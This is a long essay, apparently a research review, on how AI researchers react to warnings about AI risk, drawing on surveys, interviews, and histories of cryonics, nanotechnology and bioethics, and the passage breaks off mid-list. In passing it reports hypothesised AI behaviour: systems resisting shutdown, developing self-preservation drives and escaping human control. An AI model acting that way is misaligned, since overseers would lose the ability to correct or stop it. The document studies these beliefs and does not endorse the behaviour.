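Marius Hobbhahn tried different openings on colleagues over several years as a master's and then doctoral student in Germany. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022), he describes between 100 and 200 conversations, most of them with other doctoral students. People were less likely to take him seriously when he began with existential risk, and more likely to be interested when he began with a technical problem, such as how hard it is to see why a neural network behaves as it does.

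Hobbhahn suggests that listeners who cannot picture how AI would cause extinction assume the speaker wants attention or does not do serious research. He admits that he reacts the same way to claims that nuclear power plants or fertiliser will end civilisation. If he is right, speakers provoke this reaction by stating a frightening conclusion without the steps that lead to it.

One of his more successful pitches was rather alarming, although it did not mention extinction. He asked people to consider how fast language models were improving, imagine a model ten years in the future, and think about what could go wrong if nobody understood it or could control it. He writes that this was usually enough to make people feel that someone should work on the problem.

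Hobbhahn also stopped trying to convert people and began explaining why some researchers worry. Listeners responded better, perhaps because they felt free to draw their own conclusions, as reactance theory would predict. But they may also have responded better because he was more willing to take their questions and criticisms seriously once he stopped trying to convince them.

Postdoctoral researchers and professors dismissed the problem more readily than students did. Hobbhahn suggests this was because their status depends on their current research, he was junior to them, and they had seen earlier promises about AI go unfulfilled. He had spoken to only a handful of professors, and some of them were intrigued. The much larger 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on how likely researchers thought an extremely bad outcome was. The professors who dismissed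 Hobbhahn may therefore have done so because he was a student with a poster, not because they held firmer views than their students.

Hobbhahn found it easier to persuade researchers than to change what they worked on. Even those who agreed the problem was serious and knew they could contribute rarely changed their research. Many preferred to redescribe their existing topic so that it sounded like safety work. Hobbhahn blames academic incentives, since a doctoral student who moves into a small and unfashionable area risks publishing less. He had the most success when he suggested a step close to the person's current work. For example, he would suggest that someone who trained agents using rewards study how to design those rewards.

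All this is one man's recollection of his own conversations. He did not assign openings at random, and he may have chosen the technical opening for people who already seemed receptive. He says the conversations became much easier over about three years, and that he cannot tell how much of this was due to his own practice, his rising status or the progress of AI.

Vael Gates collected more systematic evidence in February and March 2022 by interviewing 97 researchers, 92 of them selected from people who had submitted papers to one of two leading machine-learning conferences. Their median age was about 30. Gates presented them with two arguments for why highly intelligent systems would be dangerous. The first was that these systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and the second was that they will have an incentive to prevent people from shutting them down or limiting them.

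At some point in the interview, 55 of the 97 accepted the first argument, while 40 never did. The sceptics commonly expected developers to solve the problem in the normal course of their work, or to catch faults in testing before release. Some pointed out that people don't share one another's goals perfectly either. The usual replies to the second argument were that designers would not give a system goals that created such an incentive, and that people or other AI systems would be watching. None of these objections concerned how Gates had put the case.

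Gates's team contacted the participants again five to six months later, and 95% responded. About half (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These figures suggest that researchers may listen, but they are hard to interpret because participants were reporting to the team that had interviewed them, there was no comparison group, and a lasting effect on beliefs need not be an increase in concern.

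Of the four letters, the interviews most resembled the grave one without blame, because Gates called the systems dangerous and accused nobody. But a long private conversation is very different from a letter, and Gates's team thought the format had contributed to the good reception. It allowed people to revise their opinions as they talked. Of the 30 who said at some point that very general AI would never arrive, nine later estimated when it might.

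Gates also asked some participants whether they would consider working on alignment. Of the 55 who answered, 13 were potentially interested, and almost all of them wanted to learn more first or needed a specific research question or an incentive. Those who declined often felt the problem was not theirs to solve or that they lacked the right skills. Witte's model of fear appeals would predict both responses.

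### Does unfamiliarity explain scepticism better than tone?

Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, offers a different explanation for scepticism. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% responded. About two-thirds of them were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. He asked how well they knew several technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI risk.

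Respondents' answers fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a system that misbehaves, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Others saw future AI as an agent that might escape control, and tended to expect advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation and to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned, including many who thought such risks overstated.

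Many respondents did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. For example, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. This is the idea that systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew the concept better were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated (r = −0.23). Among those familiar with the term "scalable oversight", the attempt to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of other respondents.

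Field concludes that some scepticism may stem from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with its premises. That is plausible, but a correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Part of the correlation may also come from the safety researchers in the sample, who know the terms from their work and probably chose that work because they were worried. Most of them came from the fellowship programme in which Field ran the survey. The safety researchers averaged 1.6 on a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics averaged 3.3.

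Researchers can also understand an idea without knowing the term for it. Half of Field's respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI, although most did not know the name for the reasoning behind this. In Gates's interviews, only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Roughly half of those who had not heard of it accepted the argument that systems will fail to do what their designers intended, compared with about six in ten of those who had. That gap should have been much wider if unfamiliarity were the main obstacle to accepting the argument.

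The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Grace and colleagues conduct, also supports this. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts found that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than humans gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction or a similar disaster, the same as the whole group. Those who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher estimates.

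Researchers tend to suspect that the people worried about AI risk are the ones who misunderstand AI. In the survey reported by Grace and colleagues, 55% of 671 respondents said that concerns about future AI risks come almost entirely or to a large extent from misunderstandings of AI research. Field's own data give this view a little support, because his most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning.

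Researchers' beliefs about what AI will become may matter more than familiarity. In the 2024 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 51% of researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, is inevitable. About 5% of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the greatest worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. Someone who does not expect such systems to exist has a reason to reject the warning, and neither a change of tone nor a good deal of further reading would remove that reason.

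These surveys don't show that tone is unimportant, because none of them measured what tone people had encountered. Unfamiliarity limits how much damage past warnings can have done, since people can't resent an argument they have never heard, though they may have heard a caricature of it. When Field asked for the main misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent described an AI that becomes conscious and tries to eliminate humans, as in many films.

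One commenter on Gates and Burns's study thought it was a mistake to assume that the arguments were right and only the framing needed work. Many participants seemed to know the basic case and reject it. The commenter wanted research into where the two sides disagree. Gates's interviews had done some of this, and the objections interviewees raised need replies about testing, oversight and how designers set goals.

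### A randomised test of four readings

Field's survey also includes the closest thing to an experiment on tone among AI experts. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts, and asked how much they agreed with the nine statements before and after reading. The first text was an excerpt from Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, summarising the worry that AI systems will pursue the wrong goals. The second was a well-known warning by Bill Joy, mainly about other technologies. The third was a vivid and emotional account of the near future from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The fourth was a WIRED news article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

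*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that readers became slightly more concerned, but no text had a statistically significant effect. Even Aschenbrenner's story and the WIRED article produced similar reactions. Russell's excerpt was rated most plausible and convincing, though the differences between the texts were again not statistically significant.

Both camps could claim this result. Those who fear a backfire can point out that the emotional text persuaded no better than a news article that did not mention the danger. Defenders of bluntness can reply that it did no measurable harm. The experiment was too small to support either claim. Only 87 people got past the reading stage, or about 22 for each text. A comparison between two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least:

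(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/22) ≈ 0.84 standard deviations

That is more than twice the penalty that outsiders faced for criticising people's countries in the experiment in Canada, China and Japan. A brief passage is unlikely to shift a professional's opinion of their own subject by so much. The texts also differed in content and author, as they did in Gates and Burns's study, so even a significant result would not have isolated the effect of tone.

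The written comments suggest that content mattered. One respondent objected to the style, complaining of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", but had first complained that there was no evidence. Others said that the reading projected a trend far into the future without any reason to think it would continue. They would presumably have objected to a calmer version of the same projection too.

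Russell's place in the rankings shows how much a text's rating depends on the other texts it is compared with. In Gates and Burns's study, a short 2014 essay by Russell ranked in the middle, behind texts by Steinhardt, Gates and Bowman. An excerpt from Russell ranked first among Field's four texts.

### Extinction questions in different words

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI provides a much larger randomised comparison. In 2023 each participant received one of three questions about human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Everyone also answered a broader question about the long-run effects of AI that can outperform people at every task. Grace and colleagues report these results:

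| What the question asked about | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Long-run effects of AI being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

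The two questions differ in scope as well as wording. Loss of control over AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second question covers fewer possibilities than the first. A group with consistent beliefs should therefore have given it an equal or lower probability. Instead, the mean answer was 3.2 percentage points higher, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 2022 survey showed the same pattern in much smaller groups, with means of 15.7% and 20.5%.

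The most likely reason is that the second question specifies a cause. People seem to find a disaster more probable when they can see how it would happen. This fits Hobbhahn's impression that listeners distrust talk of extinction when they know of no mechanism. It also suggests that advocates could make a grave warning more credible, without softening it, by explaining how the disaster could happen.

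The third question adds a deadline, which should also lower the answers. Its mean was slightly lower, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The fourth question asks people to assume that AI able to outperform them at everything will exist, and to divide 100 percentage points among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Its mean was far below the others, perhaps because respondents had to consider the benefits at the same time, but the question differs in too many ways to tell which difference was responsible.

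Estimates of such probabilities are sensitive to how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates gave estimates nearly a million times smaller when the question included examples of other unlikely events, such as death by lightning. Grace doubts that AI researchers would react so strongly, because they are used to numbers and those who have thought longest about the risk do not give tiny estimates.

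All of these questions mention extinction, so they don't test how the severity of a message affects researchers' responses. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael et al., 2022), a survey of natural language processing researchers, came closer. In that survey, 36% of respondents agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century on the scale of all-out nuclear war. Some of the others objected that the comparison was far too strong and said they would accept a milder version.

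More researchers would agree that AI could cause serious harm than that it could cause harm comparable to a nuclear war. The higher percentage wouldn't show that milder language is more persuasive, because the milder question also makes a smaller claim, which some researchers would accept without changing their minds. The same problem affects any comparison in which the gentler message also claims less.

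Grace and colleagues also varied the wording of a question about whether society should give AI safety research more priority. The question listed examples of such research, including work on long-term existential risks, and half of the respondents saw an additional example about reducing bias in AI. Support was almost identical in the two groups, and 70% overall wanted safety research to have more priority. The mention of existential risk evidently did not prevent most researchers from supporting the work, although they could say that society should do more without committing to do anything themselves.

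They found a similar gap between approval and action when they summarised Russell's argument that an advanced AI gives you exactly what you ask for rather than what you want. Of those who answered, 54% called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

### The dispute over the Expert Survey

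Some researchers objected to the survey itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American that many were "asked from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some questions required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, which not every researcher believes. He liked other questions, but thought the survey concentrated on how much to worry when it should have encouraged a careful analysis of each risk.

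Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it invited speculation about extinction without specifying how this would happen. He thought such vague ideas drew attention away from more urgent problems.

Dietterich and van Erven reacted to politely worded questions that blamed no one. Their reactions show that merely raising the subject of extinction can alienate some prominent researchers, as Baum had warned. But their objections were mostly about method. Dietterich wanted different assumptions and a proper analysis of risk, so a gentler tone would not have satisfied him, and van Erven wanted more detail about the danger.

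It is also unclear how many colleagues felt as they did. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, also ignored her invitation, but only because she generally does not answer emails from strangers who want her to do more work. The invitations described the topic vaguely as the future of AI progress, so most people would have had to open the survey before they could refuse because of the extinction questions. AI Impacts reports that about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. Of the people who answered at least one, 95% reached the end.

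If the words "human extinction" made most researchers defensive, more of them would probably have stopped the survey on reading that phrase. The fact that more didn't is some evidence against a strong version of the backfire argument. It is not decisive, because respondents were earning $50 or an equivalent donation to charity, and stating your own opinion is less threatening than hearing that it is wrong. In 2024 the survey team asked non-respondents why they had declined. Only 12 answered, and two of them feared how advocates would use the results.

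In 2026, O'Donovan and colleagues criticized the survey more broadly, arguing that its single number concealed how diverse and uncertain researchers' views were. When they put their own open question to researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry.

That figure depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers. They counted existential risk (3.4%) separately from worries about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together these categories come to about 10%, or less if some answers fell into more than one. That would put worries about powerful AI escaping human control roughly level with malicious use, the most common single answer. Some of the answers in these categories may have had nothing to do with catastrophe, so 10% is best read as an upper limit.

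The two teams also disagree about whose sample is better. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but their analysis includes only 4.3% of the people they invited. AI Impacts got answers from 15% of the people it contacted, and argues that its payments, reminders and vague invitations reduced the risk of hearing only from people with strong opinions. However, an open question better shows what researchers worry about unprompted, because it does not suggest extinction to them.

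Other surveys suggest that many researchers are both hopeful and worried about AI. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bao and colleagues in which 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, twice the proportion among the public. In O'Donovan and colleagues' own survey, 87% said that the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks. A speaker who assumes that researchers see no danger, or that they see AI mainly as a threat, will therefore misdescribe many of them.

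### Whom do researchers hold responsible?

Several of these studies found that researchers take deliberate misuse of AI more seriously than the risk that AI will go wrong by itself. Most of the people Hobbhahn spoke to thought a government using AI for surveillance was a much bigger problem than an AI with unintended goals. In Gates's interviews, 17 people volunteered that misuse concerned them more. Nearly a quarter of the answers collected by O'Donovan and colleagues mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

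One explanation is that misuse is easier to imagine, because it requires no assumptions about the goals of future systems. As O'Donovan and colleagues point out, worries about misuse also treat the technology and its creators as neutral and locate the problem in how other people use it. A researcher can share these worries without feeling accused. Warnings that AI systems may escape control are different because they place the fault in something researchers would have built.

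In the same survey, however, two-thirds of researchers agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for those systems' effects on the world. People may respond better to a standard than to condemnation, so an advocate could start with this one and ask what it requires of someone training a more capable agent.

In more recent interviews, researchers expressed some direct concern about their own work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, from universities and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Participants most often feared that power would become concentrated and that progress would accelerate out of public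 view.

The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth. The interviewers had also sought out prominent people to discuss this subject, so the figure of 20 in 25 cannot show that researchers in general have become more worried since 2023. It does show that some of the people closest to the technology will describe a grave danger in their own line of work when an interviewer asks about it in technical terms. No study of AI researchers has yet tested whether they would say the same to an outsider who blamed them for that danger.

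## Did early hostility hold back cryonics and molecular nanotechnology?

The backfire argument also predicts lock-in, meaning that advocates who start badly with a group of scientists undermine their own later attempts to persuade them. The usual evidence is the history of two small fields, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, whose advocates fell out with scientists in the most closely related fields.

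### Lock-in and boundary work

Lock-in occurs only if a revised version of an idea is received worse than it would have been without the first version. Continued disagreement isn't enough to show this, because a chemist who rejects an idea in 1990 and a revised version in 2000 may have found both unconvincing. We can't observe how the revised version would have been received on its own, so the best available test is to look at the order of events and compare fields that started differently.

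Boundary work is one way lock-in could happen. *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (Gieryn, 1983) describes how scientists gain authority and money by contrasting science with activities they present as unscientific. One of its cases is phrenology, the attempt to read character from the shape of the skull. Anatomists in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh insisted that only specialists could judge scientific claims, while the phrenologist George Combe held that anybody could.

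Gieryn expects scientists to do boundary work when they want to take over another profession's territory, keep authority and resources from rivals, or protect their independence by blaming outsiders for harm. All of these motives can arise even if the outsiders are polite, so scientists may treat a courteous rival for money or attention the same way as an abusive one.

A boundary can also outlast the dispute that produced it, because a society's rule stays in force until somebody repeals it and students learn from their supervisors which subjects are bad for a career.

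### Muehlhauser's two cases

Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), by Luke Muehlhauser, examines how young fields grow. The grant-maker hoped to apply the lessons to the small field of research on risks from advanced AI, so Muehlhauser chose cases partly because they resembled that field as he saw it in mid-2016, and partly because good sources existed. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and the other cases quickly.

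Two of the fields, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, had grown especially slowly. Cryonics is the practice of storing people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. By 2017 only about 250 people had undergone it. Molecular nanotechnology, a proposal to build things with molecule-sized machines, had attracted little money or scientific interest.

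Muehlhauser writes that in both fields, advocates courted the public before doing much technical work. This irritated established scientists in the closest fields, who saw unproven ideas getting more attention than their own research. Some also wrongly suspected that the publicity had brought in a lot of money. The advocates made things worse by writing dismissively about these scientists, whom they most needed to recruit, and the scientists responded with boundary work.

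One reader later suggested that the two cases might hold lessons for attempts to build a mass movement around AI safety. But Muehlhauser says he is very uncertain whether any of this slowed either field, and that the doubtful feasibility of the fields' central claims might fully explain their slow growth.

### What the cryobiologists did

*Cold War* (Darwin, 1991) is the most detailed account of the cryonics quarrel. Mike Darwin, a prominent cryonicist, describes himself as one of the "generals" in the conflict. He quotes letters, minutes and bylaws, but also relies on private conversations and anonymous informants.

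Relations between cryonicists and cryobiologists, who study the effects of cold on living things, began fairly well. Robert Ettinger published the cryonics movement's founding book, *The Prospect of Immortality*, in 1964, and some cryobiologists took an interest. In July 1968 the Cryonics Society of New York had to freeze its first patient at short notice. Its secretary telephoned the cryobiologist Arthur Rowe, who gave him practical advice. In March 1969 five cryobiologists were still on a scientific advisory council for the cryonics societies.

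Within about a year, colleagues had pressed all five to resign. One of them, Armand Karow, told Darwin that he believed the journal *Cryobiology* had passed him over for its editorial board because of his links with cryonics. Rowe became one of the movement's sternest critics and liked to compare reviving a frozen person to turning hamburger back into a cow. Later measures were more formal:

- In the late 1970s, according to an anonymous manager at a company that made storage vessels, the president of the Society for Cryobiology threatened a boycott unless the company stopped supplying cryonicists.
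- In April 1980 a cryobiologist wrote to the California Board of Funeral Directors and Embalmers, urging it to investigate cryonics organisations and stop their activities.
- In September 1982 the society adopted a bylaw that let its governors refuse or expel anyone who practised or promoted freezing the dead for later revival. Members had approved it by a large majority in a postal vote.
- In June 1985 the society's board voted, with ten in favour and one abstention, not to publish two research abstracts by cryonicists.

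The rejected abstracts are the best evidence of lock-in. They described experiments on cooling dogs and replacing their blood, which Darwin says had nothing to do with cryonics. According to its minutes, the board refused to publish them because doing so would harm the society. The society's vice-president later said on television that reviewers had found the work was not genuine science, but from the minutes, the board seems to have been worried about the authors' reputation.

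Exclusion also silenced people whom cryonicists had already persuaded. Darwin describes a well-known organ researcher who had signed up to be frozen and wore his cryonics bracelet on his ankle to avoid comment. In 1981 his supervisor threatened to dismiss him if he kept up his connection with cryonics. The hostility made him much less useful as an ally, even though it hadn't changed his mind.

### Did the cryonicists provoke it?

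If Darwin's chronology is right, cryonicists' insults did not start the conflict. He says that their replies to criticism stayed mild from the late 1960s to the mid-1970s, that they tried to reopen a dialogue later in the decade, and that they turned aggressive only in the mid-1980s, after the bylaw. Darwin had a motive to remember his side as polite. But he is proud of the later aggression and credits it with making critics more careful, so he was not trying to hide it.

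Publicity is a more likely explanation. The historian Patrick McCray recounts in *California Dreamin’* that the freezing of James Bedford, a retired psychology professor, was front-page news in January 1967. Members of the public confused cryonics with cryobiology, and cryobiologists had to keep explaining the difference. About a year after the dispute over the abstracts, the cryobiologist Peter Mazur told the society's lawyer that an association with "body-freezers" would damage members' careers and might drive some of them to leave. He also objected to the media attention and to cryonicists charging for an unproven procedure.

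Some objections had little to do with publicity or tone, so more tactful cryonicists would still have faced them. Several cryobiologists told cryonicists that they would have no quarrel with them if they stopped freezing people and paid for basic research instead. Others disliked the goal itself. One president of the society wrote in 1978 that he found the idea of preserving human beings by freezing "deeply disturbing".

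Slow growth may also have contributed to the hostility. Ettinger and another early leader believed that cryobiologists would have supported them, or at least kept quiet, if the movement had been big enough to fund their research. In 1974 a cryobiologist offered to study how well freezing methods worked, but the cryonicists could not afford it. But McCray reports that membership of Alcor, a leading cryonics organisation, rose throughout the late 1980s, when relations with cryobiologists were at their worst. Scientists' disapproval evidently did not stop all recruitment, although the movement remained tiny.

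### Drexler's assemblers

K. Eric Drexler, an MIT-trained engineer, proposed molecule-sized machines that he called assemblers. Chemists usually mix substances and let the molecules collide at random, but an assembler would hold reactive molecules in position so that they bonded where the designer wanted. By repeating such steps, it could build almost anything, including another assembler.

Drexler's popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) promised enormous benefits but warned that self-copying assemblers could threaten life on Earth. A runaway swarm of them is popularly known as "grey goo". Drexler thought the technology was inevitable and, rather than asking anyone to stop, argued that its dangers made vigorous research by the United States and its allies more urgent.

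Muehlhauser's claim that publicity came before technical work is only partly right for nanotechnology. McCray points out that Drexler first set out his ideas in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 1981, five years before the book. But he was describing machines that nobody could yet build, and he didn't publish his most detailed technical case until 1992, in a later book, *Nanosystems*.

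Drexler's popular book won over at least one important scientist. Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering a new form of carbon, read it in 1991 and later told Drexler that it had got him started in nanotechnology. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, an exchange introduced by the journalist Rudy Baum (2003), includes his letters. Smalley still became Drexler's best-known critic, and a bad first impression doesn't easily explain his opposition.

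Drexler could be combative. MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) describes his speech at a November 1998 conference held by his organisation, the Foresight Institute. He began by citing a mentor who had recommended rudeness as a way to advance science, then attacked his critics and declared that there was no real controversy. His links with cryonics also put scientists off. Even so, more than 120 of the roughly 300 people at the conference came from academic or government laboratories, and a Nobel laureate gave the main address. Many of the researchers who attended still ignored Drexler's ideas.

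### The exclusion from the national programme

Muehlhauser writes that the creators of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the US government's research programme, largely excluded Drexler. He wrongly says that President George W. Bush created it in 2003. President Clinton announced it in January 2000, as McCray and Jones (2011), in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?*, both record. Bush signed a law in 2003 that increased federal spending on nanotechnology.

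McCray says that the scientists and officials who planned the programme in the late 1990s largely ignored Drexler's contributions. This was before Bill Joy's April 2000 essay in *Wired* brought fears about self-copying machines to a wide audience, and well before Drexler's public quarrel with Smalley. Neither event can therefore explain the planners' original decision, though both may have reinforced it.

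Extravagant promises alone cannot explain it either. Toumey's *Narratives for Nanotech* (2005) notes that the programme's own documents predicted invisible aircraft and computers millions of times faster than existing supercomputers. The programme also distanced itself from Drexler's assemblers, which protected it from accusations of spending taxpayers' money on fantasies. This is the kind of boundary work Gieryn would expect from scientists with a large budget to defend.

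Drexler's supporters suffered another defeat in 2003. An earlier version of Bush's law had called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. A 2004 New Atlantis article sympathetic to Drexler reported that an industry group had asked a senator's staff to remove the study. The final law called only for a study of molecular self-assembly, which scientists had already achieved.

### Drexler against Smalley

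In September 2001, Smalley argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers could not work. He wrote that a machine that placed atoms one at a time would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, but the fingers would be too fat to fit into the space, and the atoms would stick to them.

Drexler replied in a 2003 open letter that he had never proposed such fingers and that his machines would position whole reactive molecules, as enzymes do. Smalley answered that enzymes work only in water and therefore cannot make steel, silicon or most of the other materials that modern technology needs. Drexler then explained that his factories would contain no enzymes and would use conveyors and computer-controlled positioning devices. Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and accused Drexler of living in "a pretend world".

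Smalley ended by telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He had recently spoken to about 700 school students near Houston and read 30 of their essays on nanotechnology. Nearly half of the students whose essays he read assumed that self-copying robots were possible, he wrote, and most were deeply worried about the future.

Smalley did object to the severity of the warning, even though it did not accuse scientists of wrongdoing. But he also thought that the danger was physically impossible and that talk of it threatened public support for his field. His letter cannot show whether he would have objected to the alarm if he had found the chemistry convincing.

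*Bounding an emerging technology* (Kaplan and Radin, 2011) argues that Drexler and Smalley both did boundary work in their exchange, meaning that each tried to define what counted as legitimate science. It also argues that the scientific press reduced a complicated set of uncertainties to two opposing camps.

Drexler later tried to move the discussion away from runaway machines. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing did not need self-copying machines. Drexler wrote in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that talk of grey goo had spurred fears that hampered rational debate. In October 2004 *Wired* still called him an industry outcast, according to the summary of *The incredible shrinking man* (Regis, 2004). Lock-in would explain why the milder version helped him so little, but so would chemists' continuing belief that assemblers could not work.

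### Doubtful science or a bad start?

The evidence is mixed on whether doubts about feasibility, rather than Drexler's manners, held back molecular nanotechnology. The Harvard chemist George Whitesides told MIT Technology Review in 1999 that enthusiasm for Drexler's ideas had, if anything, fallen as scientists learned more about building things at that scale. If growing knowledge made chemists more sceptical, Drexler's manners were probably not the main problem. But Jones, a physicist who had taken part in these debates, writes that the validity of Drexler's technical work has "largely been left unexamined" in its details, so some scientists may have been reacting to Drexler himself.

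Muehlhauser's two cases cannot show whether early hostility held the fields back, because publicity, disparagement and weak evidence occurred together in both. He also already knew that both fields had grown slowly when he looked for features they shared. And because he chose the cases partly for their similarity to AI risk, that similarity is not evidence that the AI risk field will also grow slowly.

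Other fields had some of these features and fared better. Law and economics, which Muehlhauser also studied, applies economic reasoning to legal rules. One of its scholars recalled colleagues who would spend six weeks studying family law and then publish articles saying everyone in the subject was completely wrong. The movement nevertheless spread to most of the leading American law schools. Its members could publish in law reviews, and conservative foundations gave it at least $4.45 million between 1985 and 1989.

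Jones gives the example of molecular electronics, the attempt to make circuits from single molecules. The field had a long record of overpromising, and a physicist complained in 1992 of its "excess of imagination" and "deficiency of accomplishment". Yet it helped shape academic nanotechnology. One difference is that its researchers worked in established laboratories, whereas Drexler, in Jones's account, never became part of any of the relevant scientific communities.

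Darwin offers a third comparison. In the early 1970s, patients with spinal injuries rejected the medical dogma that spinal cords cannot regenerate and began raising money for research. Scientists gladly accepted the money. The patients' goal was speculative too, but they were not selling a treatment or competing with the scientists for attention.

These comparisons suggest that money and professional membership can protect a field whose members are rude or make doubtful claims. But the comparisons are hand-picked, and Toumey warns that people tend to choose stories from the past that justify what they already want. He also shows that for many general lessons about new technologies, the opposite lesson is equally plausible.

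### How bioethicists succeeded despite annoyed doctors

The founders of bioethics in the 1960s and 1970s were often theologians and philosophers who wrote about decisions that doctors regarded as their own. Many doctors resented this, believing that medical expertise was necessary, and perhaps sufficient, for judging such questions. The founders still became the recognised authorities on medical ethics.

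Muehlhauser's explanation, based on a 2013 history by Robert Baker, is that American doctors had neglected medical ethics. From 1903 until the 1970s, the American Medical Association left ethical judgments largely to each doctor's conscience. In a 1972 survey, none of the 94 medical schools that replied required a course in medical ethics. Then new treatments such as heart transplants, and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, created a demand for answers to ethical questions. Government commissions and courts turned to bioethicists because they had already worked on those questions. By 1984, 84% of medical schools required a course in medical ethics or bioethics.

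Baker's comparison with Europe supports this explanation. European medical societies had kept their authority over ethics, and bioethicists there remained second-tier figures. The Dutch medical association negotiated rules on euthanasia with the legal authorities without involving bioethicists in any major decision. Outsiders' success may therefore depend less on whether they annoy a profession than on whether the profession has left a role for them to fill.

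Bioethics is also a clearer example of a lasting first framing than either of the slow-growing fields. When medical schools began to require ethics courses, they had few textbooks to choose from, so they adopted *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, by two bioethicists. Successive generations of students learned to discuss ethics in its terms. Early laws and court decisions had a similar effect. This lock-in through textbooks and institutions favoured the outsiders.

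Once courts, hospitals and medical schools wanted bioethicists' advice, bioethicists could give it without doctors' approval, which was a great advantage over Drexler and the cryonicists. Cryonicists needed cryobiologists to improve their methods, and Drexler needed chemists to build his machines. Advocates of AI safety are partly in each position because they can persuade a legislature over researchers' objections but need researchers for the technical work.

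## Did the early framing of AI risk close researchers' minds?

AI risk advocacy is a better test of lock-in than cryonics or nanotechnology because its language, its spokespeople and the technology it warned about changed at different times. If the first harsh warnings closed researchers' minds, later and milder warnings from more respected people should have met unusual resistance.

### The Singularity Institute

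Researchers neglected AI risk long before anyone harshly criticized them over it. Alan Turing wrote in the early 1950s that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 his wartime colleague I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015), a post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, quotes both men. They were among the most respected people in computing and accused no one of wrongdoing, but hardly any researchers took up the problem.

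The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, made AI risk a cause. The institute at first planned to build a superhuman AI itself, but Yudkowsky soon decided that such a system would probably destroy humanity unless its designers worked out beforehand how to make it "friendly". His conclusion was very unwelcome to the few people then trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI).

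One of them was Ben Goertzel, who led an open-source AGI project called OpenCog. He was a friendly critic of the institute, which had helped to fund OpenCog in 2008 and had given him the title of director of research. But when he wrote about the project on his blog in 2010, people influenced by the institute filled the comments with hopes that he would fail. One told him that going ahead without being completely sure the system was safe meant "committing the Holocaust".

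Goertzel answered that October in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, which the think tank IEET republished. The "Scary Idea" was that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably wipe out humanity. He could not find a clear argument for this, so he put one together from four premises and assessed each:

- Most possible minds would not care about people. He found this fairly plausible, but thought that great intelligence might bring some empathy with it.
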